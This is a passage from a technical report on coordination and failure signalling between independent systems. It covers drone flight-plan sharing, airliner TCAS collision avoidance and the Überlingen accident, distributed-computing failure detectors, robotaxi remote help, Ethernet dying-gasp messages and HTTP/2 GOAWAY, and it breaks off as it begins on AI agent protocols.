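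ASTM limits how long position reports may be missing and how long a drone may stay Nonconforming. But the warning has to travel from one supplier to another, then to an operator, then to a second drone. If that took ten seconds, a drone flying at 25 m/s would cover 250 m. ASTM does not allow suppliers to claim compliance with F3548 for avoiding imminent collisions, so drones need some other protection at close range.

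The usefulness of an alert also depends on how predictably the drone fails. If the drone is programmed to land at once, the alert needs to cover only a small block of airspace. If the operator has lost all control, the supplier may be able to mark only the area within the drone's remaining range. With five minutes of battery left at 20 m/s, that area is a circle with a 6 km radius, or about 113 km². An alert covering most of a city would disrupt many flights that are in no danger.

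An operator must also have filed a plan before its drone can use the system to announce that it is in trouble. InterUSS, an open-source project that tests this software, checks that the directory rejects any new plan that starts out as Nonconforming or Contingent.

### Experience so far

Wing and Flytrex, two competing delivery companies, began coordinating their flights this way near Dallas in May 2025, according to DRONELIFE. Companies there had set up their own technical committees and did not depend on government traffic data. About 15 companies now take part and offer around 5,000 flights a day, according to *Scaling up drone operations*, an article from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers. The system supported 500,000 American flights in the first five months of 2026.

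The article relies mainly on Wing's head of drone traffic management, Reinaldo Negron, whose company has an interest in the system's success. The figures show that competitors can share plans at scale, but not how often plans conflicted, how many drones became Nonconforming, or whether the system prevented any collisions.

ASTM estimates that comparing plans before flight makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate is calculated from assumptions and covers only collisions between drones. Negron said in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM* that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had independently validated the safety case.

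The estimate depends heavily on how many operators file plans. Suppose drones meet at random, and the risk between two drones disappears if both have filed. If 90% of drones file, both have filed in 81% of encounters. The other 19% are as dangerous as before, so the overall risk falls only about fivefold. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% of drones to file.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

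In August 2025, the FAA proposed making such services part of routine drone regulation. Its draft rule, Part 108, covers drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight. Most of these flights would have to use an approved data service provider, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). An operator could act as its own provider (FAA, *Fact Sheet BVLOS*), but any provider would need certification under a separate new rule, Part 146 (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*).

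The final rule is due by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December.

One contested provision would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. It would not apply around airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The provision would give pilots a reason to fit a transmitter, but a pilot without one would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. According to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

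Europe adopted rules earlier but has far less traffic under them. Its system, U-space, lets governments designate zones where drones must use certified service providers. The EU's aviation safety agency issued the first provider certificate only in 2025, and no zone yet exists, according to CANSO. An interim proposal called U-Space Light would let operators use automated risk maps while the full services mature. Europe could still end up with the same technical basis as America, since European guidance names the F3548 standard as a possible means of compliance (ASTM, 2023).

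### Plans that change

A published plan can commit its sender to a decision that no longer makes sense. If the sender departs from the plan, it misleads everyone who relied on it, and they might have been more careful without a plan.

Cars usually handle changes of plan by sending updates. In the simulated motorway traffic, a vehicle published a new plan whenever its path changed significantly, and otherwise about once a second. It was not obliged to follow the path it published. Frequent updates keep the information current, but they can't undo what a neighbour has already done in response to the old plan. A receiver also can't easily check a plan in advance. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* points out that sensors show what a car is doing now, and anything beyond that is a projection.

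Drone plans are more binding than car plans because suppliers have already turned other flights away from the reserved airspace. If a drone swerves out of its blocks to avoid a helicopter and its supplier cannot find a conflict-free alternative, the plan may have to become Contingent, which ends the delivery even though nothing is wrong with the drone.

The remedy is to build tolerance into the plan from the start. Suppose a drone's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the plan reserves a block of airspace extending 20 m to each side of the route, the drone will be outside it for about one second in 22. Extending the block to 30 m on each side cuts that to about one second in 370, but takes up 50% more airspace.

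The larger block burdens other operators, who must fly around it. ASTM asks suppliers to keep blocks as small as the safety target allows, but F3548 has no rule on fair access, and whoever files first keeps the space. An operator might therefore file early or ask for more space than it needs. In 2023, ASTM began a revision that covers negotiation, fairness and pre-emption by more important flights. F3548 already guards against blocks that are too small by having suppliers monitor each operator's flights over time and notify the operator if its drones leave their blocks too often.

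Emergency flights are harder to accommodate because a police drone answering a call cannot file its plan an hour ahead, and its route may cross those of several deliveries already in the air. HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America’s Public Safety Drone Programs* reports only limited testing of how to prioritise emergency and delivery flights.

Commercial UAV News describes a second layer of coordination that handles such changes during flight, and says to expect relatively few of them. That seems reasonable for parcel deliveries on fixed routes, but less so in a city where police drones and helicopters share low airspace. The industry has not settled how much to rely on each layer. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagreed about whether to resolve conflicts by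 planning in advance or as they arise.

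## Speaking only to the aircraft in conflict: how TCAS coordinates

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, exchanges messages between the two aircraft in conflict and limits each message to a choice between up and down. Engineers designed it this way because two airliners 30 seconds from a collision have no time to compare flight plans, and a general warning would not settle which of them should climb.

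A message sent only to the aircraft in conflict doesn't involve other aircraft, and it is hard to misread because it has only two possible meanings. If both aircraft already follow the same rule, neither has to wait for the other to agree.

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, engineers first tried to build systems that worked without messages or any other cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, these proved impractical, largely because the two aircraft needed a reliable link to coordinate manoeuvres in complementary directions. Systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s had a link but protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. They would also have produced so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have lost confidence in them.

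In 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS, which uses the transponders that airliners and many light aircraft already carried for air traffic control radar. An aircraft with TCAS can therefore avoid one that has only a transponder. The United States required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993, and ICAO, the UN aviation agency, extended the requirement worldwide from 2003. About 30,000 aircraft now carry it, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024), written by the FAA's TCAS programme manager.

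### From interrogation to advisory

A modern transponder transmits its aircraft's unique 24-bit address once a second. TCAS uses this address to interrogate the aircraft, every five seconds at long range and every second as it comes closer. The delay before each reply gives the distance, the reply contains the altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing.

TCAS then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau:

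tau = range ÷ closing speed

Because the thresholds are in seconds, aircraft closing quickly get a warning at a greater distance than aircraft closing slowly. The thresholds rise with altitude. Two aircraft flying level at 15,000 ft, straight towards each other at a closing speed of 900 knots, get one nautical mile (1.85 km) closer every four seconds.

1. At 11.25 nautical miles, with 45 seconds left, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and looks for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre yet.
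2. At 7.5 nautical miles, with 30 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA). It does so only if the aircraft are also close in height, which here means within 600 ft or within 30 seconds of reaching the same altitude.
3. TCAS chooses the direction, or "sense", of the RA. It calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended, and normally picks the larger gap. But it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get 400 ft of separation without doing so.
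4. TCAS chooses the strength of the RA, which is usually the mildest instruction that achieves 400 ft. In this case it is a climb or descent at 1,500 ft per minute.

Suchy reports that in American monitoring data, only about a quarter of RAs call for a climb or descent at that rate, while more than half require the crew only to keep their present vertical speed.

Tau works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, aircraft with a tau of 30 seconds are only about 310 m apart. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 0.8 nautical miles for an RA at 15,000 ft.

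TCAS assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 ft per minute. This moves the aircraft about 590 ft in the 30 seconds available, so one aircraft can achieve the 400 ft of separation if the other stays level. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,170 ft apart, but if both climb or both descend at the same rate, they collide.

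### A restriction on the other aircraft

The coordination message is meant to prevent that last outcome. Each TCAS sends it to the other aircraft once a second while the RA lasts. The message expresses the sender's choice as a restriction on the receiver. If the sending TCAS has chosen a climb, the message limits the other aircraft to downward RAs. The receiving TCAS still decides how strong its RA should be.

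The FAA calls this an intent message, but in SAE's terms it is closer to a prescriptive message, because the receiving equipment follows a rule that its designers accepted in advance. Before choosing a sense, TCAS checks whether a message has arrived from the other aircraft. If one has, TCAS takes the opposite sense; otherwise, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other, and its choice determines the sense for both. Since version 7.0, the second aircraft to detect the threat can sometimes overrule a choice that would make the two cross in altitude.

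Occasionally both systems detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same sense. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. Every address is unique, so exactly one aircraft reverses. The rule is arbitrary, but neither crew has a reason to object, since both want to avoid the collision and neither gains much by climbing rather than descending.

A pilot may respond slowly, or the other aircraft may change course after the RA, so TCAS rechecks the encounter every second. It can raise the required rate of climb or descent to 2,500 ft per minute. It can also reverse the sense, in which case the aircraft with the lower address makes the change and the other follows. In a coordinated encounter, TCAS can make only one reversal in response to changed geometry. Without a limit, the crews might have to keep changing direction in the last few seconds.

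The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would prevent more than 90% of near mid-air collisions, while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. The estimate depends on pilots responding roughly as TCAS's designers expected.

### What everyone else hears

Each TCAS unit also broadcasts its address every eight to ten seconds so that the others can count how many units are nearby. If there are many, each unit reduces its own interrogations, so that together they block no transponder for more than 2% of the time.

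TCAS reports the RA to receivers on the ground in a separate broadcast. It sends this broadcast when the RA first appears, whenever the RA changes, and every eight seconds in between. For 18 seconds after the RA ends, the broadcast includes a marker showing that the RA is over. Ground radars can also request a report. The FAA uses data from these reports to study how well TCAS performs, but Suchy notes that in practice the controller does not know about an RA until the pilot reports it.

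Leaving the controller out seemed reasonable while engineers expected the manoeuvres to be small. Radar data suggested that 90% of RAs would require less than 300 ft of vertical movement, so they were unlikely to disturb a third aircraft. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further than that and disrupted controllers' plans. Version 7.0, which airlines began to install in 1999, was partly meant to reduce these deviations.

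### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft were at 36,000 ft, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS units running version 7.

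A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, he was working alone at two screens and on two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his direct telephone lines, and a delayed Airbus approaching another airport took up much of his attention. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

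| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | |
| 36 | RA: climb. The crew begins to descend | RA: descend |
| 34 | | The crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | RA: increase descent |
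| 13 | | The crew reports "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | RA: increase climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev's flight deck pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. In his second instruction, the controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

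TCAS worked as its designers intended. At that altitude the thresholds are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for an RA, and the alerts came 50 and 36 seconds before the collision. The Boeing was about 50 ft lower, and the two systems issued RAs in complementary directions. If both RAs had been in the same direction, the Boeing's system would have reversed its own, because the Boeing had the higher address. An analysis by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first RAs.

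The Tupolev's crew would probably have avoided the collision even if they had just stayed level. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 ft when the aircraft collided. Some of that descent was due to its second RA, which TCAS issued because the Tupolev was descending too. But if the Boeing had continued at the 1,500 ft per minute its first RA required, it would still have been about 700 ft below the Tupolev's original altitude by then.

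The crew had conflicting guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, but it also listed following the controller's instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision. ICAO's procedures left the choice of action to the pilot's judgement. The crew had trained on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. BFU investigators believed the crew would have followed the RA if the controller had not spoken first.

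The collision therefore shows a weakness in the rules around TCAS more than in the message itself. The two computers had coordinated a safe solution, but the Tupolev's crew did not treat the RA as binding.

It also shows the danger of not informing a third party who can give orders. The controller did not know about either RA. The equipment could have reported them to him automatically, but nobody had activated that link. A report would have come seven seconds after his first instruction, as the Tupolev was starting to descend, perhaps too late to change the crew's decision. But it could have stopped him from repeating the instruction, and it would have shown him that the Boeing was about to descend as well. His radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

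TCAS could in principle have reversed both RAs, to a descent for the Tupolev and a climb for the Boeing. But version 7.0 allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction. The two were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 ft apart, so they never met that condition.

### Changes to the rules and the software

After the accident, international rules gave the RA clear priority over a controller's instruction. Under FAA guidance, pilots should follow the RA if the two conflict, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A crew that can definitely see the other aircraft may decide not to follow the RA, but is then responsible for keeping clear. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground still take priority over an RA (Rosenkrans, 2011, *Appreciating Value*).

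Controllers must not give an aircraft instructions that contradict an RA once its pilot has reported it. This rule protects the crew only after the report. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their RA, partly because the copilot was away from his seat and the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev.

Engineers also changed the reversal logic. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, says European analysts had reported the weakness and proposed a correction before the collision. When Eurocontrol simulated the accident with the correction, TCAS reversed the RAs, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed its new RA.

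The correction became part of version 7.1. The software detects a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft climb or descend together with little height between them, often because one crew is not following its RA. TCAS can then reverse the RAs to fit what that crew is doing. It can therefore give more weight to the other aircraft's movements than to the direction the two computers agreed on in their coordination messages.

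Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. TCAS now says "Level off, level off", even where a smaller reduction in vertical speed would be enough. The FAA accepted slightly larger deviations from assigned altitudes in exchange for a clearer instruction.

These improvements were slow to reach every aircraft. The standard for version 7.1 was ready in 2008, but ICAO did not require it on new aircraft until 2014 or on existing ones until 2017, 15 years after the collision. A common standard lets aircraft from different manufacturers coordinate without negotiating, but it also makes a known fault slow to correct.

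### ACAS X

TCAS chooses its advisories using hand-written rules and thresholds. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables that a computer calculates in advance. Designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerts and reversals. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, allowing for uncertainty about how both aircraft will move. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation and looks up each advisory's expected penalty in the tables. The balance between false alarms and misses therefore changes during an encounter.

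ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) approved a version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS. In simulations, ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS version 7.1 and produced fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Another version, ACAS Xo, has modes that prevent unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or when pilots are keeping clear by sight.

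ACAS Xa is fully interoperable with version 7.1, so an aircraft can use a different method to choose its direction without the other aircraft needing new equipment. This is a major advantage of such a limited message, because the receiver only has to obey the restriction, not understand how the sender arrived at it.

Versions for uncrewed aircraft change more. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. Turns help aircraft that climb too slowly to escape vertically. ACAS Xu can also use sensors such as radar to detect aircraft without transponders. ACAS sXu adapts the method to small drones, and its software can run on the drone or on the ground. In his 2024 tutorial, Suchy expected more ACAS X variants for existing and new kinds of users around 2026.

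### Few aircraft, one dimension and approved equipment

The rule of taking the opposite direction works for two aircraft, but three converging at the same altitude cannot all move in opposite directions. If one climbs and the other two descend, those two remain in conflict with each other, so one of them has to stay level. TCAS can keep it level by combining "do not climb" and "do not descend", but the FAA warns that an RA may not provide the intended separation from every aircraft. A fourth aircraft would have to share a direction with one of the others and move at a different rate. Controllers normally keep airliners far enough apart to make such encounters rare, but delivery drones over a city might meet in larger groups.

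Restricting manoeuvres to the vertical also makes the message simpler, because the opposite of up is down whichever way the aircraft are facing. The right combination of turns depends on the aircraft's positions and headings. Two aircraft meeting head-on can both turn right, but two flying nearly side by side on converging paths should turn in opposite directions. A system that recommends turns therefore needs more precise information about horizontal position, and its messages must contain more than a choice between up and down.

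Another drawback of the small message is that it omits the pilots' plans. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and will level off 1,000 ft below another. When it is 1,500 ft below, it is 30 seconds from the other aircraft's altitude, so TCAS may issue an RA even though the pilot intends to level off ten seconds later. Version 7.0 can delay an RA to the level aircraft by up to five seconds while it checks whether the climb slows, but this does not always prevent the RA.

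Aviation authorities deal with this false alarm by asking pilots to climb at no more than 1,500 ft per minute within 2,000 ft of their assigned altitude. At that rate, a climbing aircraft would be 30 seconds from the other's altitude when it was 750 ft below, and it levels off before getting that close. A published flight plan could also prevent the alarm, without slowing the climb, but TCAS would then depend on the plan being accurate and on the pilot following it.

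The design also depends on certified equipment. Aviation authorities approve both the TCAS units and the transponders, so both aircraft should apply the same rules. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a wrong altitude report can cause it to issue an RA in the wrong direction. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, and BFU investigators noted that an aircraft could fly for up to ten days with it out of order. A built-in monitor alerts the crew to faults but cannot force them to follow an RA.

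Software agents could borrow some parts of this design more easily than others. If two language-model agents are about to edit the same file, they could settle the conflict without negotiation by letting the one with the lower identifier go first, as long as identifiers are unique and the agents' software enforces the rule. Incompatible changes to two different files would be harder to coordinate, because the agents might not recognise the conflict and would have no simple equivalent of one aircraft climbing while the other descends.

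## Watching instead of listening: detecting failure from outside

TCAS cannot protect an airliner from an aircraft whose transponder has stopped working. Hazard messages have a similar weakness, because the first warning usually comes from equipment in the failing vehicle. A vehicle may not have time to send a message in a violent crash, and it cannot send one if its battery is dead. A car whose software places it in the wrong lane detects no fault to report.

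Many engineers conclude that safety must not depend on announcements. Each system should judge the others from outside and treat any failure signal as a bonus. Systems can still use messages such as heartbeats, because the sender transmits them while it is working and doesn't have to do anything when it fails.

### Crashes, omissions and arbitrary failures

The oldest version of this argument comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network. Researchers there sort failures by how a process (a running program) behaves towards the others:

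- In a crash failure, the process stops and does not resume.
- In an omission failure, it keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages.
- In an arbitrary, or Byzantine, failure, it may do anything, including sending different answers to different computers. This is a broader use of "Byzantine" than the one in Avižienis and colleagues' vocabulary.

Missed heartbeats reveal a crash. They reveal an omission only if heartbeats are among the missing messages, and they may not reveal an arbitrary failure, since a program can send every heartbeat on time while its results are wrong. To catch wrong results, an observer has to check them, for example by running the same calculation on several machines or by comparing a car's reported position with a radar reading. Failure predictors for language-model agents estimate the risk of failure before there are any results to check.

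### Why a slow process looks like a dead one

Suppose computer B has heard nothing from computer A for a minute. If A has crashed, B must eventually give up on it or wait forever. But if the network can delay a message for any length of time, A may be working normally while its heartbeats are still on their way. B has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule that makes it give up on a crashed computer will sometimes make it give up on a working one. A longer timeout makes this mistake rarer but cannot rule it out.

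Without a limit on delays, no deterministic method can guarantee that computers will agree on something, such as which of them is in charge, if even one of them might crash. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg proposed a way round this result. They gave each process a failure detector that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed, and they allowed the list to be wrong.

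They described detectors by two properties. Completeness concerns crashes the detector misses, and accuracy concerns working processes it wrongly suspects. A "correct" process here is one that never crashes.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Every correct process eventually suspects every crashed process, permanently |
| Weak completeness | For every crashed process, at least one correct process eventually suspects it, permanently |
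| Strong accuracy | No process suspects another before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects |

Either kind of accuracy can also be "eventual", meaning the detector may violate it for a while but must satisfy it from some point on. Neither completeness nor accuracy is useful alone, because a detector that always suspects everyone is complete and one that never suspects anyone is accurate.

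Weak completeness is as good as strong completeness if each observer regularly sends its list of suspects to the others. A receiver adds those names to its own list and removes the sender's name, since the sender must have been running to send the message. So even a system that detects failure by watching needs some announcements, though these come from the observers rather than the failed process.

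Chandra and Toueg proved that weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy are enough for agreement, provided that more than half of the processes do not crash. Five computers can therefore still agree if two crash. The majority matters because a broken network might split the computers into two groups that suspect each other, and only one group can contain three of the five.

If the detector keeps making mistakes, it may delay the computers' decision, even forever, but it will not make them reach conflicting ones. An earlier system called Isis forced any suspected process to shut down, so even a false suspicion became true. That is tolerable for a server with a spare, but much less so for a drone in flight.

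### What a shorter timeout costs

In practice, most detectors use timeouts. In a simple version, B starts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives from A and suspects A if the timer runs out before the next one. Chandra and Toueg describe a variant in which, if a heartbeat arrives from a process that B already suspects, B stops suspecting it and allows it more time in future. This means B will take longer to notice a real crash.

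Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, found two faults in the simple timer. A heartbeat that arrives unusually quickly starts the timer early, so the next one is more likely to miss the deadline. And if A's last heartbeat before a crash is badly delayed, B starts its final timer late and so detects the crash late. They fix both faults by basing each deadline on when A sends the heartbeat, not when B receives it. The basic version needs synchronised clocks, but it lets B detect every crash within a fixed time, however slow the network is.

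In their worked example, a detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. The detector meets these requirements if the monitored process sends a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and the deadline for each heartbeat is 20.03 seconds after it is sent.

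By that deadline, A has sent two more heartbeats, and any one of the three would show that A is running. Each of the first two has a 1% chance of being lost. The last has only 0.09 seconds to arrive, so it has about a 2.1% chance of missing the deadline. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.021, or about two in a million. B checks about every ten seconds. The same formula gives the chance for other deadlines if everything else stays the same.

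| B detects a crash within | Heartbeats that must all fail to arrive in time | Average time between false suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 13 hours |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 55 days |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 15 years |

Each extra ten seconds that B waits makes false suspicions 100 times rarer. More frequent heartbeats can also speed up detection. If A sent one heartbeat a second and B allowed four chances for one to arrive, B would detect a crash in about four seconds and falsely suspect A about once in 18 months, but A would send ten times as many messages.

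These figures are based on the assumption that the network loses each message independently. Chen and colleagues note that this assumption holds only if heartbeats are far enough apart. A router that takes 45 seconds to restart would lose at least four consecutive heartbeats from every computer behind it, and B would suspect them all at once.

A failure detector's accuracy depends on how often it makes mistakes as well as how much of the time it is right. A detector that makes one four-minute mistake every 16 minutes is right 75% of the time, and so is one that makes a one-minute mistake every four minutes. But the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters if each one triggers a lot of extra work, such as moving tasks to another machine.

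### Cars that must be safe on their own

Developers of automated vehicles apply similar reasoning to their radio links. Waymo states that its driving system "does not rely on a constant wireless connection to operate safely". Waymo (2020) said in its safety report that its cars find their position by comparing detailed maps with live sensor data, "rather than rely on GPS".

Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, has remote staff who advise a truck when it requests help. The company told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that if nobody answers, "the safety of the truck should not be affected". The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, told the senator that its onboard system must approve any suggestion from remote staff and can reject, adjust or delay it.

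These statements concern links to the companies' own staff and satellite positioning, and none is a claim that hazard messages from other vehicles are useless. But the same reasoning applies to those messages, and it is stronger when they pass between strangers. A heartbeat works only if the observer expects one. About one European car in a hundred has a radio for these messages, so silence from beyond a bend is normal and gives almost no evidence about whether the road is clear.

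A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this approach when it hit nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. This is a safe response to silence because the cars don't take the absence of a red light as permission to go. But they sometimes request confirmation of their choice from remote staff. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars crossed 7,000 dark signals successfully, but some froze and caused traffic jams.

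Waymo said that a spike in requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

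The cars' response to missing help may have been safe for each car, but it obstructed everyone else. A vehicle that stops in its lane whenever it is unsure becomes an obstacle that others have to detect, which is the situation hazard messages were designed for. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that we should judge the combined safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant.

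Relying on onboard systems also makes their errors matter more. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He was criticising rivals that rely on a single AI system, but a car that misreads its surroundings could benefit from an outside warning.

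### The dying gasp

Network engineers have used timeouts for decades, but they have also added failure signals. One is the "dying gasp", a last message that some equipment sends as it loses power. Some home fibre terminals store a little energy to send it, and switch off the parts that use a lot of power before transmitting.

On Ethernet links that support it, the dying gasp is a flag in the regular message that also serves as a heartbeat. Nokia gives its standard meaning as "An unrecoverable local failure condition has occurred." Without the flag, the device at the other end has to wait until the silence has lasted long enough to suggest a failure. An interpretation of the 2004 standard by IEEE, the engineering body that issues it, refers to a five-second timer. In that time, a fully loaded one-gigabit-per-second link could send 625 megabytes to a device that has failed.

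The message also gives a cause. IEEE's standard alarm codes distinguish a loss of power at the customer's terminal from a loss of incoming light, which might mean a broken fibre. A timeout would look the same in both cases, so the operator might send a technician to repair a cable when a customer had unplugged a box.

Another Ethernet signal covers a fault that is easy to misread from outside, in which a device can still transmit but no longer receive. Squire (2007), in *Definitions and Managed Objects for Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (OAM) Functions*, explains that Ethernet hardware with this fault traditionally stopped transmitting too. The newer standard lets some devices keep sending, so they can report which half of the link has failed.

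The dying gasp has several gaps:

- Some equipment cannot send it. In one Nokia range of switches, every model can process a dying gasp from another device, but the support table marks only four of its six entries as able to generate one.
- The message may not get through before the power runs out. An HP switch manual on ManualsLib deals with this by having the switch repeat the message non-stop, whereas it reports a link fault only once a second.
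- The rules may forbid it. Messenger, in *Sending Dying Gasp frames before discovery completes*, asked why a device could not send one until the two ends had finished identifying each other. He wanted his equipment to send it unconditionally whenever its power supply failed.
- Its meaning can be ambiguous. According to Nokia's *Dying Gasp*, a device also sends the flag when an operator deliberately turns off link monitoring on a port.

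Timeouts can go wrong too. The question that prompted IEEE's interpretation described two devices that each time out and enter a fault state. In that state, neither is allowed to send the message the other needs to recover, so both stay stuck. IEEE replied that the problem was being considered in a revision of the standard.

### Notice of a planned shutdown

A server that is about to shut down for maintenance has plenty of time to warn its clients. In HTTP/2, a protocol that lets browsers and other clients send many requests over one connection, the server sends this warning in a message called GOAWAY. The 2022 standard, published by the RFC Editor, requires a client that receives it to stop opening new requests on that connection. GOAWAY also includes the number of the last request the server might have acted on.

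Suppose a shop's software has sent six orders, numbered 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 (clients use odd numbers), and then receives a GOAWAY with the number 7. It can safely resend orders 9 and 11 to another server, because the first server guarantees that it has not processed them and never will. Orders 1 to 7 may still go through on the old connection.

If the connection had gone dead without warning, the software could not have known which orders the server had processed. Sending them all again might charge some customers twice, and sending none might lose sales. A different timeout would not help, because a timeout shows only that the server has stopped responding, not what it did beforehand. The best argument for announcements is that this information exists only inside the system that is about to stop.

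Requests may already be on their way when the server sends its notice, so the standard recommends sending two messages. The first is a GOAWAY with the highest possible number, so the client stops sending new requests but none already on their way are rejected. After at least one round trip, the server sends another GOAWAY with the number of the last request it might process. It can lower this number later but never raise it, because the client may already have sent the higher-numbered requests elsewhere.

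Clients cannot count on this warning. The developer ejona reported in *HTTP/2 in nginx does not use double-GOAWAY for graceful connection shutdown* that nginx, a widely used web server, skipped the two-step procedure. The standard also allows a server to drop a misbehaving client without notice. Equipment between the two may silently discard an idle connection, in which case neither end has anything to announce. HTTP/2 therefore has a separate message, PING, that either end can send to check whether the other still answers.

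### Keeping the timeout

Suppose 80% of failures come with a notice that arrives almost at once, and a timeout catches the rest after five seconds. The average wait falls from five seconds to about one, but the longest wait is still five seconds, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to plan for that.

The notices could even do harm if they made engineers less watchful. Engineers might take silence as a sign that an agent was working and lengthen the timeout to 60 seconds to avoid false suspicions. The average wait would then rise to 12 seconds, which is worse than with a five-second timeout and no notices.

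An agent must therefore never treat a missing signal as evidence that another agent is healthy. A car that receives no warning before a blind bend still has to slow down enough to stop within the distance its driver can see. But an early warning would let it brake gently, which would also give the car behind it more time to react.

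## What agent-to-agent protocols let AI agents say

A language-model agent often has no independent way to check another agent's messages, as a car can check a nearby car's messages against its own radar. If it delegates work to another company's agent over the internet, it may see only the replies, so the message format largely determines which of that agent's failures and intentions it can learn about.

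The best-known open formats are Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A2A handles communication between independent agents, while MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that A2A's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations now support the protocol.

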